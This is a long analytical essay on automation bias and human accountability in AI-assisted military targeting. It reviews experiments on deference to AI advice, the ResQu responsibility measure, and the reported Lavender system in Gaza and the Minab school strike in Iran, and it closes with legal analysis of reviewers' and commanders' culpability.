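*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with no time limit. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

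After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed team member, which was either an AI or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer, and they changed it 23% of the time.

People's knowledge of AI affected how often they followed its advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answer in about 20% of cases after an AI advised them. The figure was 25% among people who knew a little more and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

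But a changed answer is a sign of automation bias only if the advice was wrong and the person could have known it. Most participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right (53%), barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who will listen to a machine than of who will ignore good evidence to do so.

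Kahn and colleagues partly solved this problem when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study of similar age who had also attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the earlier participants. They then looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

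In those rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. That rate is probably much too high. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, which would produce about 1,580 trials, and the analysis contains 1,592. Random advice would contradict the first answer only about half the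 time, so the analysis seems to include the trials in which the AI agreed. If so, cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as averse.

The cadets' lower rate of bias holds despite this problem. They were right more often to begin with, so wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases if the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% if it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. This result counts against the view that deference is a special problem with machines. It suggests that an officer who accepts a program's suggestion too easily might have accepted an analyst's just as easily.

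Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the Army's training explains the cadets' results. West Point selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. None was yet an officer, and none had to make hundreds of identifications in one shift. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

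### Decisions to shoot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In two experiments, participants briefly saw images marked as enemy combatants or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their final choices were right only about 50% of the time, which is about what guessing would achieve.

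*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which participants viewed simulated battlefield scenes and said whether they would shoot. In some scenes, software detected and labelled people and objects. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes. This result weakens the case for the labels as much as the case against them. It does not cover scenes that are hard to read, which are mainly where an army would want such software.

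The experiments closest to real targeting are the two in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a rebuilt decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

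*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars keep predicting, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

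His complaint is fair, and the study is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey the machine. However, it compares trust in software with trust in people, and neither level of trust is necessarily right. Suppose that half of all recommended targets are unlawful, and that officers approve 90% of those from human analysts and 80% of those from software. The officers trust the software less than the analysts, but they still approve far too many of its recommendations. For the same reason, an explanation that makes officers more willing to approve a strike is an improvement only if the strike is lawful.

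The experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because people seem to resist a machine when they have evidence of their own and know how to read it. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's assessment, and most of them gave way. The Australian participants could see the scene clearly and ignored the labels. The cadets were good at recognising aircraft and seldom changed a correct answer because of the AI. The Israeli result fits this pattern less well. Those participants relied on others for the facts but were still wary of the software, perhaps because the decision was so serious.

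### What makes people check more carefully

Letting people see the machine fail helps somewhat. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 participants who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others, but the researchers concluded that such training might not remove the risk completely.

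People who use an accurate machine get few such lessons. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an army improves its targeting software, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller proportion of the remaining mistakes, though fewer mistakes could still get through overall. If the software's error rate drops from 10% to 1% and reviewers go from catching half of the errors to catching none, uncaught errors fall from 5% to 1% of the software's decisions.

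Requiring people to justify their decisions has had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in a similar 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable made no significant difference. The pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

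Accountability is supposed to affect how people behave before an attack as well as what happens to them afterwards. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that soldiers who can blame their equipment will take less care. The experiment on pilots suggests that the threat of blame may not be enough to restore that care, at least among professionals who already have strong reasons to avoid a crash.

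The aircraft experiments also give some idea of how large the other effects are.

| What differed | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Skill at the task | After AI advice, people with no correct practice answers changed their answer more than 25% of the time, and people with a perfect score 18% |
| Less time and a more obscured aircraft | People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice |
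| Description of the AI as extensively tested | The public was about 1.7 points more likely to change its answer |
| Being a West Point cadet | People followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time instead of 18% |

We can't tell from these figures how much an extra minute would help. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds combined a shorter time limit with a more obscured aircraft, and the difference between 7 and 10 seconds is small. More time also doesn't help when the feature that distinguishes a friendly aircraft from an enemy one is completely hidden, because the person still has to guess.

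According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective software designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them more independent than an officer whose work begins with a list of recommended targets. An army could do the same by asking officers to assess a building before they see the software's assessment, but it would lose much of the speed that makes the software attractive.

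Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures may require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. The resulting mistakes would then come from senior commanders' decisions, as with the Patriot crews, and not from any bias in the soldiers. Better training would not prevent such mistakes.

### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, try to quantify how much a person contributes to an outcome. Their measure is how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's output is known. The person contributes nothing if an observer can predict the outcome exactly from that output, while the outcome depends entirely on the person if the output gives no information about it.

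For a machine that makes a single recommendation, the measure is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is what finally happens. H is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability *p*, it is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 0 if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the chances are even. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that is left after one has seen the recommendation. In more complex systems, Y includes everything that the machine measured, analysed and selected.

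Suppose that a machine examines 1,000 buildings and recommends a strike on 500 of them. An officer vetoes 10% of these recommendations and never orders a strike that the machine did not recommend. The calculation has three steps:

1. The officer strikes 450 of the 1,000 buildings, so the probability of a strike is 0.45. The uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z), is 0.993 bits.
2. If the machine recommends no strike, there will be none, and no uncertainty remains. If it recommends a strike, there is a 90% chance of one, which leaves 0.469 bits. Each case occurs half the time, so H(Z | Y) is 0.234 bits.
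3. The officer's share is 0.234 / 0.993, or about 0.24.

If the officer always agrees with the machine, nothing is uncertain once the recommendation is known, and the share is 0.

The score says nothing about whether the vetoes were any good. Suppose that 50 of the 500 recommendations are unlawful, and compare four officers.

| The officer... | Share | Unlawful strikes | Lawful strikes vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
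| always agrees | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| vetoes exactly the 50 unlawful recommendations | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| vetoes 50 recommendations at random | 0.24 | About 45 | About 45 |
| tosses a coin over every recommendation | 0.62 | About 25 | About 225 |

The perfect officer and the one who vetoes at random get the same score, and the one who tosses a coin gets the highest. The measure therefore reflects how much an officer influences the result, not how good their judgement is. It can even miss influence. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the result.

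The measure is also ambiguous as a test of a safeguard, because a low share may mean that the officer is useless or that there is rarely anything to correct. If only one strike recommendation in 1,000 is unlawful and the officer catches every one, she prevents all the unlawful strikes, but her share is only about 0.006 because she almost always agrees with the machine.

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from a person's duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. By their measure, an officer who approves everything the machine recommends has a share of 0. She is still a murderer if she knows that one recommended target is a hospital full of patients and approves the strike because she wants them dead. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so a court can learn little from it about a single strike. Douer and Meyer later developed measures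 for a single past event in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).

The measure is more useful for testing a claim that a system keeps people in control. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and lets a person overrule it every time. They assume that the machine and the person can each partly tell the two apart, that each has separate information, and that any given mistake carries the same weight in the machine's decisions as in the person's. In their main example, the person's share drops below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good at this as the person, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times as good. This is because a sensible person will nearly always agree with a much better machine, even when free to overrule it.

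The share rises again if the designers and the person disagree about which mistakes are worse. If the designers mainly wanted to avoid missing a target and the officer mainly wants to avoid killing civilians, she has good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine. This result supports including a person whose priorities differ from those built into the software.

Douer and Meyer also found that the score can be the same whether the weapon waits for a person's approval or fires unless the person objects. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". But the two arrangements score the same only because the model ignores time. A person who needs twenty seconds to decide can stop a weapon that waits, but not one that fires after ten. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable. In the weapon example, it further assumes that the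 person is perfectly rational and knows exactly how accurate the machine is, conditions that few officers in a war would meet.

### How responsible people felt

To compare real people with this ideal, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two experiments with 90 students in total. The students played factory quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. The students gained points for correct answers and lost them for mistakes.

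Douer and Meyer made the task easy for some students and hard for others by changing how much the lengths overlapped, and they also varied the system's accuracy. They compared the share that an ideal inspector would have had with the share the students actually had. They also asked the students to rate how much they felt they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's own ability | Automated system | Ideal share | Actual share | Felt contribution |
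|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, but with different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six groups, the students' felt contribution closely tracked their actual share, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between the ideal and actual shares was even higher, at 0.98, because the groups came in nearly the same order on both measures. The shares themselves did not always match, and students with low ability had nearly four times the ideal share when they used the accurate system.

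Those students overestimated their own ability and interfered too much. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the light. In this case, a larger human share meant worse decisions. If the same thing happened with an accurate weapon, an army could report that its operators had a great deal of influence, even though that influence made its strikes less accurate.

The students' feeling of having contributed depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had done. An officer who believes her software is excellent may therefore feel that she hardly contributed to a strike, even if she had a real opportunity to stop it. Douer and Meyer suggest that people who contribute little may lose motivation, or may interfere more than they should to feel involved.

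None of these results measure guilt, since the students were rating their part in sorting imaginary factory goods, and nobody could die if they were wrong. When Douer and Meyer asked whether a person who used the system "remains responsible for the classification process", even students with low ability who had used the accurate system averaged 4.3, well above their average of 2.5 for their own contribution. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but the students may have thought that people can be responsible for a job even if the machine does most of it.

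### Testing narrow and nominal involvement

No published experiment appears to compare narrow with nominal involvement. A researcher could give two groups of officers the same recommendations, some of them wrong. The first group would see only a label and have ten seconds to respond. The second would have an hour with a file on each building, but would not know how the software had chosen it. If the second group caught many more of the wrong targets, that would show that narrow involvement can catch errors that nominal involvement misses. Adding a third group that also knew how the software worked and where it tended to fail would show how much that knowledge helps.

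The existing studies give only hints about the result. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were close to nominal involvement. They had the authority to decide, but so little information that a robot could usually change their minds by disagreeing at random. The Israeli personnel were closer to narrow involvement, since they made a real decision about information that others had prepared. They were more sceptical of software than of human officers, which suggests that narrow involvement does not always lead to unquestioning approval. It is unclear whether they doubted the right recommendations.

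Almost all of these experiments also begin after the machine has shown a person something. In real targeting, software may already have decided what the person will see. War on the Rocks (2026) calls one version of this problem the "triage trap", in which the system filters out the alternatives and shows the commander only the target it recommends. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. A commander in the triage trap may examine the target carefully and show no automation bias, but still never learn that there was a better choice.

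An officer with narrow involvement is especially exposed to this problem, because she knows little about the earlier steps. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that people have a significant share in the outcome only if they add something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information. An hour with a file is useful if the file contains a recent photograph or a report from someone who has seen the building. If the same software compiled the whole file, the officer has much more time than the operator with ten seconds, but she may have no more evidence to check the machine against.

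## AI-generated target lists approved by people in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used decision-support systems to help choose targets in Gaza, and according to press reports the United States has done so in Iran. A person formally approves each strike these systems recommend, so both militaries can say that a human makes the decision. How much that approval means is harder to establish, because most of the evidence on Gaza comes from anonymous officers whose account the Israeli army rejects, and most of the evidence on US software used in Iran comes from leaks.

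### How Lavender scored people

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an investigation of a system called Lavender. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system looked for members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and described roughly this process:

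1. The army gave the software data about people it already believed to be militants.
2. The software learned which features those people shared. Being in a chat group with a known militant is one possible example.
3. It searched surveillance data on almost everyone in Gaza for the same features and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.
4. Officers chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

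The list reached about 37,000 names, according to the officers, and the Lieber Institute dates this to the first six weeks of the war.

A high score meant that someone resembled a militant, which can happen for innocent reasons. Police officers and rescue workers may communicate in patterns similar to militants', and a man may be using a phone that a militant once owned. The army may have made this worse by its choice of training data, which included some civil defence workers, according to a summary of the investigation in Fortune (2024). The software may therefore have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of membership in Hamas.

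About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring them to find out why the software had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human". In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, he said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The military wings have no women, so a woman's name suggested an error.

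### The Israeli army's answer

The army denied the central claim in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of operatives whom soldiers could attack. In the full statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army added that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. It also said that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

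Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, since the army's directives may have required an independent examination that busy officers skipped. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But scoring how likely people are to be militants is a way of predicting whether they are militants, so either the officers or the army must be wrong on that point.

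Fortune could not verify the anonymous sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The officers' account is detailed, and they had little to gain by describing their own work that way, but six people's accounts can't show how every unit behaved.

### What the figures imply

If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people who were not militants. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish it in less than three days.

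A hundred officers working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days. This would have slowed the bombing considerably, but an army with a large intelligence service could have managed it. If reviewers spent only seconds on each name, it was because someone preferred speed or did not think the extra checks worthwhile.

The figure of 3,700 counts people the system would have marked wrongly, not people killed, since the army did not strike everyone on the list. The error rate is also an estimate. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own habit, and no published order set a time limit.

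Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of the errors. If women made up one in ten of the people Lavender wrongly marked, the check would have removed 370 women and left 3,330 men. It could not have shown that a man was a policeman, shared a militant's name or had bought a second-hand phone.

Most of the danger to civilians would have remained even if everyone on the list had been a militant. Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed marked men at home, where they were easier to find, and that in the early weeks it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. If 100 such strikes each killed three bystanders, and ten of the targets were civilians marked by mistake, 310 civilians would die. Correct identification would prevent those ten strikes and save 40 people, but the other 270 would still die because they lived with or near a real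 militant.

### Later evidence about Gaza

Reporters have since corroborated parts of the account. Later in April 2024, the Guardian described a recorded 2023 talk by an Israeli colonel who worked on AI for military intelligence. The colonel explained how machine learning had helped find unknown Hamas members during the 2021 fighting. The colonel's description is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it uses AI to identify operatives. However, the talk predates the war, and the colonel also said that people made the decisions.

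In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it still followed the law. The report matters more than another anonymous description of Lavender would, because senior officers gave the order and somebody could be asked to justify it.

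Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and a system that lists buildings, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that using them risked violating the law of war, particularly the duty of distinction. These general findings do not establish that a particular strike was unlawful.

There is no publicly known prosecution over the use of Lavender. The ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, but mainly because civilians had been deprived of food and other essentials. The court's public summary did not mention targeting software.

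The Israeli army has punished officers for a strike when it wanted to. Two days before +972 published its investigation, Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. Within a week the army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others. The victims worked for a well-known charity, several were foreigners, and investigators could work out who had misread what. A family in Gaza whose house was bombed because of a wrong score has none of these advantages and may never learn that there was a score.

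### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead. Independent investigators counted 157, 123 of them children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

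The evidence that the missile was American is strong. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that American military investigators provisionally concluded that US forces were probably responsible. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

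In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school was clearly identifiable and found no sign of military use, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the Americans had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and had not verified this adequately. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

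The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into that city. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports 22 deaths there, whereas Reuters reports 22 dead and injured combined. Neither account mentions AI in connection with Lamerd.

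The evidence on why the missiles hit the school is less direct. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times report of the military's preliminary finding that Central Command took the coordinates from an outdated entry in a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The entry placed the school inside a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. This is compatible with the UN mission's account, since the Americans may have believed that the commander was somewhere in the compound and used an old description of it.

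The claims about software are even weaker. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Crust News relays another Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and "an overreliance on AI". Neither account explains what that overreliance was. Maven may have copied the outdated entry, or it may have analysed images of the site and failed to recognise a school. It may also have worked as designed while staff skipped a check because they trusted its recommendation.

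Who is responsible depends on which of these happened. If Maven copied the entry, the people who had failed to correct the database for ten years made the original mistake, and the software only passed it on faster. If Maven misread images, investigators should look at whoever tested it and approved it for this use. If staff skipped a check, they may be at fault, or the commander who told them it was unnecessary may be.

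David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since people have to plan and order the launch of a Tomahawk, the type of cruise missile that hit the school. But this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry, and it leaves open what that person knew. If they saw only an entry for a Revolutionary Guard building and a recommendation from software that used the same entry, the recommendation gave them no independent evidence that the entry was correct.

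A recent photograph might have saved the school. The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at them, but US staff presumably had much longer to check fixed targets like the school, because the United States chose when to start the war. They may have had less time if reports of the commander's presence arrived late.

### What happened after Minab

Congress repeatedly asked for answers about the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported one such demand in July. The same month, CNN reported problems with a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* described the review as late, while Crust News understood CNN to mean that nobody had ordered it. Investigators did interview service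 members who took part in the strike.

In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and other reports said that the Pentagon would hold back the results until after the November elections. By early December, more than nine months after Minab, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published them, disciplined anyone or paid the families. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US military published its findings and announced discipline for 16 people within seven months.

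Central Command has tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More software could help if it brings in new information. Suppose an analyst and a program each miss 10% of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but if both rely on the same outdated database, they will miss the same targets and the figure stays near 10%.

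*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the US military's earlier experience with Maven for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after its introduction. The software did not necessarily cause the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. The war in Somalia is also very different from the one in Iran.

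### The person who approved the target

| | Lavender, if the officers' account is accurate | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person approving the target know? | That the system had marked a man, and perhaps that about one name in ten was wrong | Not public. Possibly only that a database listed the building as military |
| What could that person change? | He could reject the name, but had little chance of finding a reason to | He or she could probably have asked for a recent image |
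| Who has been held to account? | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Was that deserved? | Partly for the reviewers. Much less clearly for those who set the rules | Nobody can judge individuals fairly until the Pentagon says who did what. The lack of any public explanation is not deserved |

According to the officers, the Lavender reviewers' involvement was nominal because they had the authority to refuse a target but lacked the information to use it. According to the army, analysts examined each target independently, so their involvement was real. The involvement of the person who approved the school as a target is harder to classify. If that person had time to study the target but did not know how old the information was, their involvement was narrow.

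### Could a reviewer with 20 seconds be guilty?

If a reviewer approves a man the system marked, honestly believing he is a militant, and the man turns out to be a paramedic, the reviewer lacks the intent that the Rome Statute requires. The army had told its officers that the system was good enough to use, which makes it easier to accept that the reviewer held that belief.

A reviewer who knew about the 10% error rate is in a worse legal position. With each approval, he knowingly accepts a one in ten chance that the target is a civilian. Because that risk is far from practical certainty, his guilt depends on the unsettled law on recklessness. Under Additional Protocol I, people also count as civilians in cases of doubt, but Israel has not joined the protocol, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule.

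The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he handled dozens a day. If he approves 50 targets, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. He can therefore be almost sure by the end of a shift that he has approved a strike on a civilian. A prosecutor would still have difficulty using this, because a charge normally concerns a particular strike, and the officer knew of only a 10% risk for each one.

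The reviewer has less of an excuse than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew thought they would die if they waited, whereas a man asleep at home poses no immediate threat to an intelligence officer at a desk. How much the reviewer is to blame depends largely on whether he could have taken longer. He neglected his duty if he could have opened the file and didn't bother, but more of the blame is his superiors' if they expected dozens of approvals a day and would have replaced anyone who slowed down.

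A reviewer who notices that the target drives an ambulance, realises that the system has made a mistake and approves the strike anyway knows that he is attacking a civilian. He is guilty under any reading of the law, even if he had only 20 seconds to decide. Following an order would not be a defence, because an order to kill a known civilian is plainly unlawful.

### The officers who set the thresholds

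A reviewer sees one name at a time, but the officers who chose the cut-off, accepted the error rate and decided how much checking to require could see how those choices would affect the whole list. According to Abraham's sources, commanders lowered the cut-off when they wanted more targets, and the system began to mark more police officers and civil defence workers.

The average error rate does not show the effect of such a change. In this example, the figures in the middle row are reported and the others are invented.

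| Cut-off | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate among the names this cut-off adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 2% |
| As reported | 37,000 | 3,700 (10%) | 13% |
| Loose | 60,000 | 15,000 (25%) | 49% |

If an officer moves from the reported cut-off to the loose one, almost half of the 23,000 people he adds are not militants, though he might tell a superior that the list is still 75% accurate. Reviewers would not notice the difference, because each new name looks like the earlier ones on their screens.

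A known error rate of 10% across 37,000 names meant that the officers who approved the system could be practically certain it would mark civilians and that some of those civilians would die. That does not by itself make them war criminals, any more than it does the general who approves Sparrow's aircraft for a long campaign. A prosecutor would have to show that the officers meant the attacks to hit civilians, or were at least indifferent to whether they did. An officer who accepted 10% because he thought human analysts made more errors is in a different position from one who lowered the cut-off because he had run out of targets that day.

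Simpson and Müller's tolerance level gives a moral test. An error rate of 10% means one non-combatant for every nine combatants, far worse than the one in a hundred they used as an illustration. They require a comparison with human soldiers, which nobody can make because there are no public figures on how often Israeli analysts were wrong without Lavender. But they also require the risk to be as low as technology allows, and checking each name for 20 seconds when an hour was possible does not meet that condition.

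These officers are hard to charge under the law. A rule that excused reviewers from looking at the raw intelligence seems a clear breach of the duty to take precautions, but neither of the main treaties makes that breach a crime. Command responsibility may not apply to them either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a reviewer who honestly believed the list was accurate may not have committed one. A commander who doesn't tell reviewers the error rate would therefore be protecting both them and himself from prosecution.

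Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. A commander who wanted civilians dead and gave their names to unsuspecting reviewers to approve would therefore be guilty. But the prosecutor must still prove the commander's own intent, and most officers who set a careless threshold probably wanted to kill militants quickly.

The limit on bystander deaths is a more promising basis for a charge. It is a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who permits 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant has put the expected harm in writing, so a prosecutor has much less to prove about what the officer knew. The dispute would be over whether 20 deaths is clearly excessive, and the law sets no number. The Rome Statute lists this crime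 only for international armed conflicts, so the court would have to decide whether the fighting in Gaza was one.

### Where to look for accountability

Despite these difficulties, investigators should begin with the policies, because the officers who set them had time to think, could see the test results and could change the outcome for thousands of people with one decision. Investigators could ask for the results of each sample, when the cut-off changed, who approved the changes and how long reviewers spent on each target. These records are a smaller and more useful body of evidence than the memories of every officer who approved a target.

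One objection to blaming policymakers is that it excuses the reviewers too easily. An officer who says he added nothing as a human knew his check was meaningless and continued anyway, when he could at least have reported the problem. But a reprimand for not reporting it suits his role better than a murder conviction, and reprimanding him does not reduce the blame due to the people who designed the check.

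Responsibility for a policy is also often divided among many people. Analysts report the error rate, lawyers advise on it, a committee recommends a threshold and a general approves it. Each can blame the others, much as the people in a targeting chain can. Unless the army makes one named officer answerable for each threshold, convicting someone for the policy may be no easier than convicting someone for the strike.

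The Minab strike involved similar decisions, though it had no known cut-off score. Somebody was responsible for keeping the database current, and somebody decided that staff could use its entries without a recent image. An impeachment resolution against the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, notes that he had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements before the strike. That would be relevant if the requirements would have caught the error, but nobody has yet shown publicly that they would have.

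The UN mission has gone further than anyone in finding fault at Minab, concluding that the failure to update the intelligence was more than negligence and that "the US" had been aware of a substantial risk and acted recklessly. That conclusion treats recklessness as enough for a war crime, which is disputed, and attributes a state of mind to a country. To convict anyone, a court would have to find that a particular person was aware of the risk. The ICC is unlikely to hear a case, since neither the United States nor Iran is a member. An American court-martial could, but the Pentagon holds most of the evidence about who knew that the entry was out of date.

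## The Tempe crash: a safety driver convicted after an automated car killed a pedestrian

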